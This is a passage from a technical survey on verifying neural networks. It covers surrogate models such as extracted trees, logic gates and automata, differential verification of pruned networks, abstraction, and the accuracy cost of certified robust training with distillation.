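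1. Let the network control the system, and record each state it reaches and the action it chooses there.
2. Train a decision tree on these records.
3. Let the tree control the system. Its mistakes lead to states that the network never reached. Record what the network would have done in them, and add this to the data.
4. Train a new tree on all the data, and repeat from step 3. At the end, keep the tree that does best in validation.

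Before training each tree, VIPER resamples the data so that a state appears more often if a wrong action there would lose more future reward. The weight of a state $s$ is $V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$, where $V(s)$ is the future reward if the network stays in control and $Q(s,a)$ is the future reward if the next action is $a$ and the network then takes over. In Pong, the weight is near zero while the ball is far away, because any move may leave time to recover, and large just before the ball arrives, when a wrong move loses the game. This weighting made the trees about ten times smaller.

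Trees with fewer than 1,000 nodes matched the network's perfect scores on Atari Pong (with positions and speeds as inputs instead of pixels), a toy version of Pong, and balancing a pole on a cart.

Bastani and colleagues tried to prove that the tree never loses at toy Pong. The ball moves in straight lines and each leaf of the tree gives a fixed action, so the game is linear within each of a limited number of regions, and a solver can check it. They only needed to show that a ball starting in the top half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps, because the same argument then applies again. Although the tree had a perfect score in play, the solver found a starting state from which the tree loses. Making the paddle slightly longer fixed this.

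The results for the cart and pole are weaker. One proof covers only the first ten steps and uses a linear approximation of the physics. Another shows that the system settles, but uses a polynomial approximation of the physics.

All three tasks have only a few state variables. Extraction has evidently not solved the problem for harder tasks, since *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) still calls the lack of rigorous guarantees a major barrier to using neural controllers.

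A developer can also keep both models. *MoËT* (2019) mentions an approach in which an extracted program acts as a shield for the network. For example, the one-dimensional system from the section on controllers follows $x_{t+1} = 1.2x_t + 0.1u_t$, with $u$ between −4 and 4, and the controller $u = -3x$ provably brings every state between −2 and 2 to zero. A shield would apply the network's $u$ if the next state stays in that range, and the simple controller's otherwise. At $x = 1.5$, a network output of $u = 4$ would move the state to 2.2. The shield would instead apply −4, the simple controller's −4.5 cut to the allowed limit, and the state would move to 1.4. The state therefore never leaves the range, whatever the network outputs, but it may not settle at zero.

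### Turning a network into logic gates

A surrogate can also lose most of what the network learned. In *Making Logic Learnable With Neural Networks*, Brudermueller, Shung and colleagues (2020) translated small medical networks into logic gates so that a SAT solver could examine them. They rounded each neuron's output to a few bits and trained a small random forest to predict the rounded value from the rounded outputs of the previous layer. They then wrote each forest as a circuit of AND and NOT gates and joined the circuits. For comparison, they translated the networks directly, using gates that carry out the multiplications and additions.

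One dataset concerns whether patients with gastrointestinal bleeding need hospital treatment, and the other concerns how long veterans with HIV survived. For each method, the table shows the better result from two levels of rounding.

| Network (hidden neurons) | Network's accuracy | Via random forests | Direct translation | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeding (12) | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.3% | 50% |
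| Bleeding (22) | 85.9% | 59.3% | 52.5% | 50% |
| HIV (15) | 63.2% | 49.8% | 63.2% | 33.3% |
| HIV (60) | 75.6% | 39.4% | 35.0% | 33.3% |

The translations of both larger networks did little better than guessing. Each forest only approximates its neuron, so errors can build up from layer to layer. The gate networks of Petersen and colleagues avoid this because training chooses the gates directly. The translated circuits were also large, and the SAT solver took up to about six hours on one with 912,589 gates.

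### When a proof carries over to the original

Suppose the network $f$ stays in use and a developer has verified a surrogate $g$. Suppose also that someone has proved that every output score differs by at most $\delta$ over the whole input set:

$$|f_i(x) - g_i(x)| \le \delta \quad \text{for every class } i \text{ and every input } x \text{ in the set.}$$

If $g$ predicts class $y$, its margin over another class $i$ is $g_y(x) - g_i(x)$. In the worst case, the network's score for $y$ is lower by $\delta$ and its score for $i$ is higher by $\delta$, so

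$$f_y(x) - f_i(x) \;\ge\; g_y(x) - g_i(x) - 2\delta.$$

The network is therefore certain to predict $y$ too if the surrogate's margin exceeds $2\delta$.

With $\delta = 0.3$, the margin must exceed 0.6. A margin of 0.5 is too small because if the surrogate's scores are 1.0 and 0.5, the network's could be 0.7 and 0.8, which would change the class. A margin of 0.7 is enough because if the surrogate's scores are 1.0 and 0.3, the network's are at least 0.7 for the first class and at most 0.6 for the second.

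A proof that the surrogate is locally robust is therefore not enough. The verifier has to prove the stricter property that the margin stays above $2\delta$ everywhere in the box.

Bounding the difference in margins directly can give a better result. If every score of the surrogate is 5 higher than the network's, $\delta$ is 5, but the margins and predictions are identical. A decision tree that returns only a class has no margin, so transferring a proof from it requires proving that the tree and the network choose the same class on every input in the set.

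### Proving that two networks are close

The bound $\delta$ has to hold for every input in the set, so proving it requires a verification query on both networks together. In general this is no easier than verifying one network. If $g$ always outputs zero, for instance, the query is whether the scores of $f$ stay between $-\delta$ and $\delta$, which is an ordinary verification query about $f$. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) notes that the problem is coNP-complete and proves the same for deciding whether two networks always choose the same class.

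If bounding the difference between $f$ and its surrogate $g$ is as hard as verifying $f$, using the surrogate saves no work. It can be worthwhile if the two networks are nearly the same, for example because $g$ is a copy of $f$ with rounded or pruned weights. The developer can then also reuse a single bound for every property they prove about $g$.

Ordinary verifiers make poor use of the similarity between the two networks. In an example from *ReluDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and Wang, 2020), one network computes $2.1x$ and the other $2x$, for $x$ between −1 and 1. Their output intervals are $[-2.1, 2.1]$ and $[-2, 2]$, and subtracting one from the other gives $[-4.1, 4.1]$. But the true difference is $0.1x$, which stays within $[-0.1, 0.1]$.

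ReluDiff pairs each neuron with its counterpart in the other network and passes the difference itself from layer to layer. If the paired neurons have weights $w$ and $w'$ on inputs $h$ and $h'$, then

$$wh - w'h' = (w - w')\,h + w'(h - h').$$

The first term is small if the weights are close, and the second is small if the two networks' outputs at the previous layer are close. If two inputs to a ReLU differ by $d$, its outputs differ by an amount between 0 and $d$.

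Paulsen and colleagues first compared a network with an identical copy. ReluDiff proved in under a second that the outputs match within any chosen tolerance. Of the two general verifiers they tried, DeepPoly could not prove this, and ReluVal timed out after several hours.

They then cut the weights of 49 networks from 32 bits to 16 and posed 842 queries, with a limit of 30 minutes each. ReluDiff proved 745 of them, and the better general verifier proved 413. On the largest network, which reads MNIST digits and has four layers of 1,024 neurons, ReluDiff proved all 100 queries in which three pixels could take any value, but only 22 of 100 in which every pixel could change by three grey levels. The MNIST queries allowed each score to differ by up to 1 between the original and the reduced network, and the scores mostly lie between −10 and 10. A proof therefore guarantees that both networks make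 the same prediction only if the leading score is more than 2 ahead.

Teuber and colleagues built a stronger tool, VeryDiff, which tracks each difference as a linear formula in the inputs plus error terms. They tested it on pruned networks, some of them retrained. In each query, the tool had to determine whether two networks stay close on a given set of inputs. On MNIST, VeryDiff proved 352 queries and α,β-CROWN proved 175, though α,β-CROWN was better at finding counterexamples. On networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, VeryDiff proved 150 and α,β-CROWN proved 121. VeryDiff's advantage may shrink as the weights of the two networks move further apart. The method also needs networks with the same number of layers, so it does not apply to a student network with a different depth or to a decision tree.

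### Similar scores and equal classes

Two networks with similar scores can still predict different classes. The margin is close to zero near the boundary between two classes, so the transfer condition fails there however small $\delta$ is. VeryDiff's difference tracking slowed down proofs that two networks always predict the same class. Such proofs are usually impossible over a large input region, because pruning moves the boundary.

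Teuber and colleagues therefore require agreement only where the original network is confident. Classifiers usually convert their scores to probabilities with the softmax function, which makes each probability proportional to $e^{f_i}$. If a class has a probability of at least $p$, its score leads every other score by at least

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Inputs classified with 90% confidence have a lead of at least 2.19. The two networks agree on all such inputs if $\delta$ is at most 1.09, by the transfer condition, which works in both directions.

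On networks that classify particle jets for the Large Hadron Collider, VeryDiff proved 77 queries of this kind and α,β-CROWN proved 18. But some of the guarantees cover very little. For three networks, both tools could prove agreement only above a confidence of 99.99999%.

### Equivalence work in 2026

Pruning whole neurons leaves some neurons in the original network without a counterpart. *SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) fills the gaps with dummy neurons that always output zero. It requires the two networks' scores to be close only on a given share of the inputs in a region, not on all of them. To check this, it computes linear bounds on the difference and applies Bernstein's inequality, which limits how often a quantity with low variance can be far from its mean.

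The resulting guarantees can be very conservative. In Li and colleagues' example, $x$ is uniform between −1 and 1, and the difference lies between $0.09x - 0.45$ and $0.03x + 0.40$. SimCert's method guarantees a difference of at most 0.5 for 23.6% of inputs, up from 13.9% with an older inequality. But the bounds guarantee it for every $x$ above −0.56, which is 77.8% of inputs. This is easy to calculate directly with one input variable but much harder with hundreds.

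Other recent tools check global robustness, the query Kresse and colleagues posed for logic-gate networks, by comparing one network's outputs on two similar inputs. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) extends VeryDiff's method to this query. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a new way to split the problem into cases. Suppose the inputs of two paired ReLUs differ by an amount between −1 and 1. When the inputs are equal, the outputs are too, but the linear approximation allows the outputs to differ by anything from −0.5 to 0.5. Handling positive and negative input differences as separate cases removes this error. On 817 problems, splitting this way solved more queries in less time than splitting individual ReLUs. It should work for two different networks as well, but Fukuda and colleagues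 tested it on only one network at a time.

The equivalence checkers discussed in *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) compare two implementations of the same large language model, for example in different software frameworks. They can reveal programming errors, but they don't compare a model with a smaller one distilled from it.

### What agreement on samples shows

Without a proof, a developer can run both models on random inputs and count disagreements. If the true disagreement rate is $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

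$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a surrogate agrees with the original network on all 3,000 test inputs, the disagreement rate is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take about three million tests without a disagreement. The test inputs must be new, because a surrogate tends to agree with the network on the data used to fit it.

A disagreement rate of 0.1% may be too high for a controller. At 100 decisions a second, it allows a disagreement every ten seconds on average. The limit also applies only to inputs drawn the same way as the test inputs. An attacker looks for inputs on which the substitute and the network disagree, and new conditions can make such inputs common. In Hadad and colleagues' experiments, fewer than half of the circuits that matched their network on samples matched it throughout the input region. The bridges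 between sparse and dense language models are also supported only by experiments.

### Extracting automata from recurrent networks

Well-chosen tests find more disagreements than random sampling. A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates its state, a list of numbers, after each symbol. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) look for a finite automaton that accepts and rejects the same sequences as the network. An automaton also reads symbols one at a time, but it has a limited number of states and fixed rules for moving between them, so people can inspect it and programs can verify it easily.

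Weiss and colleagues use L*, a 1987 algorithm that learns an automaton from the answers to two kinds of question. The first is whether the automaton should accept a given sequence, which they answer by running the network. The second is whether a proposed automaton is correct. Nobody has a practical way to answer this exactly for a recurrent network, so they approximate the answer.

1. Treat all of the network's states as a single group.
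2. Build a rough automaton from the groups, and explore it alongside the one that L* proposed.
3. If the two conflict, run the network on the sequences that show the conflict.
4. If the proposed automaton is wrong, return the sequence to L* as a counterexample. If the grouping is too coarse, split one group in two and start again from step 2.
5. If the two automata match, accept the proposal.

Every counterexample is real, because it has been checked against the network itself. But even when the two automata match, the network may differ from both. The automaton can also grow to more than 30,000 states, so the researchers stop the process at a set time or size limit.

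The method has been most useful for finding faults. For some networks that had classified every training and test sequence correctly, the extraction quickly produced short sequences they misclassified.

### Surrogates outside the data they were fitted to

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a simplified model that matches the original on familiar data still matches it on unfamiliar data. They trained small transformers to close brackets of 20 types, nested up to ten deep. They then simplified an attention head by keeping only the main directions in which its queries and keys vary.

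With four of 32 dimensions left, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, the original remained almost perfect, but the simplified model often differed from it. Anyone who had studied only the simplified model would have underestimated how well the original handled new patterns.

Another simplification, which made the head attend only to its highest-scoring token, led to the opposite mistake. It matched the original on every test except those with deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate. A favourable result for the surrogate would therefore have overstated how well the network in use performs.

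The same problem appeared in models trained to predict the next character in Java code. Friedman and colleagues simplified one head at a time and looked only at characters that the original model predicted correctly. For words that had occurred earlier in the code, simplifying one head, which appears to copy earlier text, cut agreement with the original to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on other programming languages. The gap was smaller for spaces and keywords, which depend more on nearby characters.

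These were small models, and the researchers simplified only one part of each. They suggest that simplifying a whole circuit might widen the gap.

### Smaller networks that are safe by construction

In 2020, Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz proposed a way to build a surrogate that needs no separate bound on how much its output differs from the original network's. Their method, abstraction, merges neurons so that the smaller network's output is never below the original's. A proof that the smaller network's output stays below some limit therefore also covers the original. Local robustness can be stated in this form, with a rival class's score minus the correct class's score as the output and zero as the limit.

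For example, take inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ between 0 and 1 and the network

$$f = 2\max(x_1 - x_2,\, 0) + 3\max(0.8x_1 - 1.2x_2,\, 0).$$

Both neurons can only raise the output. To merge them, keep the larger of the two weights on each input, which are 1 and −1, and add up the outgoing weights. The result is

$$g = 5\max(x_1 - x_2,\, 0),$$

which is at least as large as $f$ for every allowed input, with one ReLU instead of two. Its highest value is 5, so the output of $f$ is certainly below 6.

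If the limit is 4.8 instead, the smaller network exceeds it at $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$, where $g = 5$, but the original network outputs only 4.4 there. The counterexample is false, so the method splits some of the merged neurons and repeats the query. In this example, the split restores the original network, whose highest value is 4.4, so the property holds.

In a deeper network, one neuron may raise the output along one path and lower it along another. The method first splits such neurons into copies that each have only one effect, which can make the network up to four times as large before merging starts. Abstraction saves time only if the merged network is much smaller and still precise enough to prove the property. If the method has to separate most of the merged neurons again, verifying the original network directly would have been faster.

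## Measuring what verifiability costs in accuracy

Most of the methods so far make a network easier to verify or explain by restricting what it can compute, and they usually lower its accuracy. Measuring this drop requires a second network for comparison, ideally the one the developer would otherwise have used.

### Choosing the baseline

A network with certified robustness can reasonably be compared with either of two baselines. The accuracy gap from an ordinary network is the total loss from getting the guarantee, and the gap from an adversarially trained network is the loss from verifiability alone. The networks being compared should have the same architecture, since a larger network may do better however it was trained.

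The table gives the standard accuracy of three networks with the same seven-layer convolutional design. Mao and colleagues trained the ordinary network, and De Palma trained the other two.

| Task | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Certified training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 91.3% | 88.2% | 81.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.3% | 78.2% | 55.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 48.0% | 47.2% | 43.8% |

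On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 2/255, training a network to resist attacks lowered its accuracy by about 3 percentage points, and making that resistance provable lowered it by another 7. At 8/255, the drops were 13 and 23 points. The certified network at 8/255 was therefore 36 points less accurate than a standard network, but 23 points less accurate than one trained only to resist attacks, so a reported drop in accuracy means little unless the baseline is named.

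Researchers should also tune the baseline as carefully as their own method, because a weak baseline can hide a loss of robustness from making a network verifiable. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the network that Mao and colleagues trained against PGD attacks classified 35.9% of images correctly under attack, and their best certified network classified 36.1%. But De Palma's PGD-trained network, with nearly the same standard accuracy, reached 41.6%, and a newer form of adversarial training called EDAC reached 42.5% in Mao and colleagues' tests. The certified network is about 6 points less robust than either of these.

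A fair comparison gives three figures for both the network trained to be verifiable and the baseline: standard accuracy, accuracy under a strong attack, and certified accuracy. Without accuracy under attack, a reader can't tell whether the baseline isn't robust or the verifier just couldn't prove that it is. The comparison should also state the perturbation radius, the verifier, its time limit per image, and how many images it checked.

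### Learning from a robust teacher

De Palma asked whether an adversarially trained network could help reduce the accuracy lost by making networks verifiable. In the method, CC-Dist, a student network learns by distillation to imitate an adversarially trained teacher of the same design, while also training on proved bounds.

The student imitates the teacher's features, which are the values that enter the last layer. Let $h^t(x)$ be the teacher's features on an unperturbed image and $h(x')$ the student's features on a perturbed one. Ideally, training would minimise the largest difference over the box around $x$,

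$$\max_{x'} \lVert h(x') - h^t(x) \rVert^2,$$

but computing this maximum exactly is too hard. CC-Dist approximates it in the same way that CC-IBP, the certified training method it builds on, approximates the worst-case classification loss.

1. Run the teacher on the unperturbed image and record its features.
2. Attack the student and record its features on the adversarial example.
3. Use interval arithmetic to find a lower and an upper limit for each of the student's features over the whole box.
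4. Move both limits towards the value from step 2, leaving a fraction $\alpha$ of the original distance.
5. For each feature, take the squared distance from the teacher's value to the farther limit. Add these up, multiply by a constant, and add the result to the CC-IBP loss.

Suppose the teacher's value for a feature is 2, the student's value under attack is 1.5, and the interval is $[0, 4]$. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the interval shrinks to $[1.485, 1.525]$ and the penalty is $0.515^2 = 0.27$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, it shrinks to $[0.75, 2.75]$ and the penalty is $1.25^2 = 1.56$. A small $\alpha$ therefore makes the student match the teacher mainly under attack, while a large $\alpha$ also makes it narrow its intervals.

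On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, distillation raised standard accuracy from 79.8% to 81.6% and certified accuracy from 63.5% to 64.4%, averaged over six runs. At 8/255, standard accuracy rose by about a point and certified accuracy hardly changed. On Tiny ImageNet, standard accuracy rose by 2.6 points and certified accuracy by 1.2.

The teacher has to be robust. With an ordinary network as the teacher, certified accuracy at 2/255 was 62.5%, one percentage point lower than without any teacher. A stronger teacher with a different architecture did not help either, although De Palma trained it for fewer epochs.

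Distillation also takes more compute. Training, including the teacher's, took 17% longer on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 70% longer on Tiny ImageNet. Verifying the CIFAR-10 student would take an estimated 30 hours, compared with 20 hours for the network without distillation.

### The teacher and the student compared

Because the teacher and the student share an architecture, comparing them also shows how much accuracy a network loses when it is trained to be easy to verify. The table gives the teacher's figure first and the student's second. ImageNet64 is a collection of small photographs in 1,000 classes. The attack is AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, and the verifier had up to 600 seconds per image. Verifying the teachers takes so long that De Palma compared certified accuracy on only the first 500 test images.

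| Task | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy, first 500 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.23% → 81.55% | 73.26% → 70.71% | 1.2% → 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 78.16% → 55.13% | 41.62% → 36.80% | 0.0% → 35.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 47.18% → 43.78% | 34.17% → 32.30% | 17.4% → 32.6% |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 40.30% → 28.17% | 25.34% → 17.87% | 0.0% → 5.6% |

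On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 2/255, the student's standard accuracy was 6.7 points lower than the teacher's, but the verifier could prove robustness for 64.4% of images, compared with 1.2% for the teacher. The teacher withstood slightly more attacks, so the student's advantage is that most of its robustness can be proved, not that it is more robust.

At 8/255, the student lost 23 points of standard accuracy, and a better verifier could recover almost none of that loss. On the full test set, the student withstood attacks on 36.8% of images and the verifier certified 35.5%, so at most 1.3% of images were robust but not certified. Reducing the loss at this radius would require a better training method or a different architecture, such as SortNet's.

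The true loss in accuracy may be larger than these figures. De Palma chose each teacher for how well its student performed, so a network tuned for its own accuracy might do better than these teachers.

### Imitating the teacher's outputs

Melis and colleagues use a simpler form of distillation, AD-CERT. The student imitates the teacher's class probabilities instead of its features, and the interval bounds stay out of the imitation. If $p^t(x)$ is the teacher's list of probabilities on the unperturbed image and $p^s(x_{\text{adv}})$ the student's on the adversarial example, the loss is

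$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p^t(x)\,\|\,p^s(x_{\text{adv}})\bigr) + \alpha\,L_{\text{IBP}}.$$

The KL divergence measures how far apart two lists of probabilities are, and it is zero when they are equal. Its slope with respect to the student's score for class $i$ is $p^s_i - p^t_i$, so training stops adjusting a score once the student's and teacher's probabilities for that class match. If the teacher gives 80% to "cat" and 10% to "dog", the student's score for "cat" should ideally exceed its score for "dog" by $\ln 8 \approx 2.1$. Ordinary adversarial training has no such target, because a larger gap in favor of the correct class always lowers the loss. Melis and colleagues suggest that a finite target makes the loss smoother.

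To resist attacks, the student must learn to imitate the teacher on perturbed images. When Melis and colleagues removed the interval bounds and trained a student to match the teacher only on unperturbed CIFAR-10 images, the student reached 89.9% standard accuracy. Under attack, however, it classified only 30.7% of images correctly, compared with 72.4% for the teacher.

On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation radius of 2/255, AD-CERT reached 79.2% standard and 65.1% certified accuracy. CC-Dist's published figures are 81.6% and 64.6%, so it seems to trade a little certified accuracy for higher standard accuracy. However, when Melis and colleagues trained a CC-Dist network with their own teacher and settings, its certified accuracy was only 59.8%. They acknowledge that more tuning might narrow the gap.

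De Palma had also tried imitating outputs, with a different formula, and found it worse than imitating features. It is unclear from either comparison whether imitating outputs or features is better, because the certified accuracy of CC-Dist differed by almost 5 points between two research groups, about ten times the difference between the two methods' published results.

### Comparing whole trade-off curves

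Such differences in tuning had made earlier progress look larger than it was. On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, the best newer methods had a published certified accuracy 0.52 points higher than plain IBP's. When Mao and colleagues trained all the methods in one program and tuned each of them, the gap shrank to 0.15 points.

They still chose a single network for each method, usually the one with the highest certified accuracy, although settings such as $\alpha$ could have given a different balance. Kaulen and colleagues therefore compare a curve for each method, called its Pareto front. A network is on the curve if every network from the same method that beats it on one measure does worse on the other.

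For each method and task, the researchers ran three searches of 100 trials. Each trial trained a network with new settings, and a statistical model used the results so far to predict which settings were most likely to improve the curve. A complete verifier then checked the best networks for up to 1,000 seconds per image.

The table compares Mao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks with similar ones from these curves. Each cell gives standard accuracy, then certified accuracy. IBP and CROWN-IBP are the older methods, and SABR and MTL-IBP are the newer ones.

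| Method | 2/255, Mao and colleagues | 2/255, Kaulen and colleagues | 8/255, Mao and colleagues | 8/255, Kaulen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.5%, 56.0% | 69.2%, 56.0% | 48.5%, 35.3% | 51.0%, 35.4% |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.6%, 57.1% | 76.3%, 60.9% | 48.3%, 32.6% | 52.5%, 34.4% |
| SABR | 77.9%, 63.6% | 80.2%, 64.4% | 52.7%, 35.3% | 56.1%, 34.3% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8%, 64.4% | 79.9%, 64.5% | 54.3%, 35.4% | 54.2%, 35.3% |

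CROWN-IBP gained the most from tuning, with almost 9 points more standard accuracy and 4 points more certified accuracy at 2/255. The newer methods remained ahead at this radius, and they led by more on Tiny ImageNet. But at 8/255, the best overall curve included networks from all four methods, and on MNIST at 0.3 it included networks from all but CROWN-IBP.

Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at large radii has stalled. One of their IBP networks reached 52.6% standard accuracy and 35.1% certified accuracy at a radius of 8/255. De Palma's distilled network is only 2.5 points better in standard accuracy and 0.4 points better in certified accuracy.

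Tuning can also work about as well as distillation at 2/255. One tuned SABR network reached 82.0% standard and 64.1% certified accuracy without a teacher, about the same as CC-Dist. Kaulen and colleagues did not tune any distillation method, so tuning might improve CC-Dist too.

Even the curves from Kaulen and colleagues are somewhat optimistic, because they followed common practice and chose settings by performance on the test images, as De Palma did. They then repeated the search with a separate validation set and measured the networks on the test images. At 2/255, the new curve was worse for every method, and at 8/255 it was worse almost everywhere. Part of the drop may come from training on less data, because a fifth of the training images were set aside for validation. But they conclude that earlier results considerably overstated how well these networks would do on new images.

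Chance also affects the results. Retraining the selected settings with three random seeds gave standard deviations as high as 0.5 points, and some settings had made it onto the curve through a lucky run. Many reported improvements in certified training are no larger than this, including AD-CERT's 0.5-point lead over CC-Dist at 2/255.

### How a reported cost can mislead

A weak baseline makes the loss in accuracy look smaller. At 8/255, Melis and colleagues report that their student's standard accuracy was 19.9 points below that of its teacher, which reached only 73.6%. De Palma's student was 23.0 points below a teacher that reached 78.2%, but it was still the more accurate of the two students.

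Comparing methods at a single configuration can show a difference that comes mostly from the choice of settings. In Mao and colleagues' results at 8/255, MTL-IBP appears to gain almost 6 points of standard accuracy over IBP at the same certified accuracy. Against the tuned IBP network with 52.6% standard accuracy, the gain is less than 2 points.

Certified accuracy on a small subset of the test images can be far from the accuracy on the full set. On ImageNet64, De Palma's student network had a certified accuracy of 5.6% on the first 500 images but 14.0% on all 50,000. A random sample of 500 would usually come within about 3 points, so these images must be harder than average. The set has 50 images per class, and if the files are sorted by class, the first 500 cover only ten of the 1,000 classes. On Tiny ImageNet, the subset gave the higher figure, with 32.6% on the first 500 images and 27.9%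 on all of them. This is why the student's certified accuracy in the table is higher than its accuracy under attack, which would be impossible if both were measured on the same images.

Mao and colleagues report a certified accuracy of about zero for adversarially trained networks, based on only ten images. Even if those images were a random sample, a score of zero out of ten would show only that the true figure is below 26%, with 95% confidence. De Palma's teacher for Tiny ImageNet had a certified accuracy of 17.4%, and at that rate ten random images would all fail about 15% of the time. On CIFAR-10, De Palma's results for 500 images confirm that the figure is close to zero.

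Long time limits make the benefit look larger than it would be in use. In published results that Kaulen and colleagues quote for MTL-IBP at 2/255, CROWN certified 51.4% of images, while branch and bound, given up to half an hour per image, certified 63.2%. De Palma acknowledges that such verifiers are too slow to check each input in real time. A system that needs real-time checks should be judged by the lower figure.

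Long time limits also make fair comparisons slow. Verifying the best MTL-IBP networks for one curve took 1,311 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, and 208 hours with a limit of 100 seconds. Kaulen and colleagues recommend that researchers focus on networks that are quick to verify instead of raising the time limit further to certify a few more images.

Finally, an average does not show which inputs lack a guarantee. Mao and colleagues compared networks from six certified training methods on MNIST at a radius of 0.3. None of the six networks could be certified on 452 of the 10,000 images, whereas almost no images would have fallen in this group if the networks had failed independently. Combining several such networks would therefore help less than one would expect from their separate scores.

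### Costs across the methods

The table gives one example of each approach. The baselines differ from row to row, so the figures do not rank the methods.

| Approach and example | Compared with | Cost | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU stability loss (Xiao and colleagues, CIFAR-10 at 8/255) | Same training without the loss | Standard accuracy from 50.7% to 40.5% | Certified accuracy from 7.1% to 20.3% |
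| Certified training with distillation (De Palma, CIFAR-10 at 8/255) | Adversarially trained teacher | Standard accuracy from 78.2% to 55.1% | Certified accuracy from 0.0% to 35.8% on 500 images |
| Limited Lipschitz constant (SortNet, CIFAR-10 at 8/255) | ReLU network of Melis and colleagues | None here; standard accuracy 1 point higher | Certified accuracy from 35.8% to 40.4% |
| Binarized network (Jia and Rinard, small network, CIFAR-10 at 8/255) | Xiao and colleagues' network with the stability loss | Standard accuracy from 40.5% to 37.8%; certified accuracy from 20.3% to 18.9% | Verification about 1,860 times as fast |
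| Logic gates with a small last layer (Kresse and colleagues, Adult) | Logic gates with a larger last layer | Accuracy from 83.4% to 82.6% | Much faster proofs that cover every possible applicant |
| Non-negative weights (El Harzli and colleagues, loans) | Best published model | Accuracy from 65.2% to 60% | Provable explanations in 5 seconds, but with nearly all features |
| Additive network with few interactions (Refaeli and colleagues) | Same kind of network with all pairs | At most about 1 point of accuracy | Shortest explanations on nine of nine datasets |
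| Self-explaining network (Bassan and colleagues, CIFAR-10) | Ordinary training | 2 points of accuracy | An explanation with each prediction, without a proof |
| Controller trained on bounds (Shi and colleagues, quadrotor with lidar) | Training on counterexamples | Training time from 7.5 minutes to 2 hours | Proved region 164 times as large |
| Sparse language model (Gao and colleagues) | Dense model of similar ability | 100 to 1,000 times the compute | Circuits about 16 times smaller, without a proof |
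| Extracted decision tree (Bastani and colleagues, Pong and cart-pole) | Original network | No loss of score | A controller that a solver can check |
| Translation into logic gates (Brudermueller and colleagues, larger HIV network) | Original network | Accuracy from 75.6% to 39.4% | A circuit that a SAT solver can examine |

The binarized network's standard accuracy is 13 points lower than that of the first-row network trained without the stability loss. The table shows a drop of less than 3 points for binarization because it uses the first-row network trained with the stability loss as the baseline, and that loss had already lowered accuracy by 10 points. Even the network trained without the stability loss is far less accurate than De Palma's teacher on the same task, but its design is older and smaller, so verifiability cannot explain the whole difference.

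The accuracy lost to non-negative weights may be overstated for the opposite reason. The baseline is the best published model, which is the best of many attempts by different researchers and may have only its training data in common with the monotone network. An unrestricted network with the same layers would have been a fairer baseline.

Accuracy is also the wrong measure for some rows. Making a controller provable can make it move more slowly or use more energy, and neither its training time nor the size of its proved region measures these effects. A fair comparison would run it and the controller it is compared with from the same starting states, and measure how quickly and with how much effort each reaches the target.

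## Judging whether the assurance is worth the cost

A proof is worth obtaining if it could change a decision, such as whether to deploy a network or refer a case to a person. Obtaining one usually means giving up some accuracy or using more compute, and the proof may cover less than the people relying on it assume.

### What a proof adds

Making a network easier to verify doesn't necessarily make it more robust. De Palma's certified student made more mistakes on normal images than its uncertified teacher and withstood slightly fewer known attacks. The teacher is therefore the better choice against known attacks, no matter how many images the attackers change. The student's advantage is that no attack within the radius, known or unknown, can push its accuracy on the test images below the certified figure.

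This guarantee matters most when attackers can adapt. Someone who wants to fool a deployed network can study it and invent a new attack, so tests against old attacks may be misleading. On Jia and Rinard's binarized networks, for example, a standard attack missed many images that the verifier showed to be vulnerable.

Assurance also matters when errors are rare but catastrophic. Aviation authorities expect a catastrophic failure to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone, with 95% confidence, would take about three billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years. A proof that covers every input in a set can replace some of that testing. Regulators and buyers can also check a proof without trusting the developer's choice of tests.

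The guarantee is worth little for an app that sorts holiday photos, because nobody attacks the app and its mistakes are harmless. The student would also make about 670 more mistakes per 10,000 photos than the teacher.

A fast verifier can also be useful while a system is running. Suppose an attacker has changed each pixel of an image by at most $\varepsilon$. If the verifier proves that every image within $\varepsilon$ of the received one gets the same class, the original image gets that class too, so the attack did not change the class. That class may still be wrong, because the network may have misclassified the original. The system can refer images without such a proof to a person.

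### A pixel radius is not an injury

People fear that a car will hit a pedestrian, but a typical proof covers only images whose pixels each change by at most 2/255, or 0.8% of the brightness range. Many ordinary changes exceed that limit. If a white line on a black road moves sideways by one pixel, some pixels go from black to white, a change 127 times the permitted size. The proof doesn't cover this change, though the network may handle it correctly.

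Researchers have written properties that are closer to real events. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* describes one set of queries in which a camera moves through a room. The best tools settled 99 of the 100 queries, but the movements are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre or a quarter of a thousandth of a degree. In another set, a second neural network generates sheared versions of handwritten digits. Those proofs cover real distortions only to the extent that the generator reproduces them accurately.

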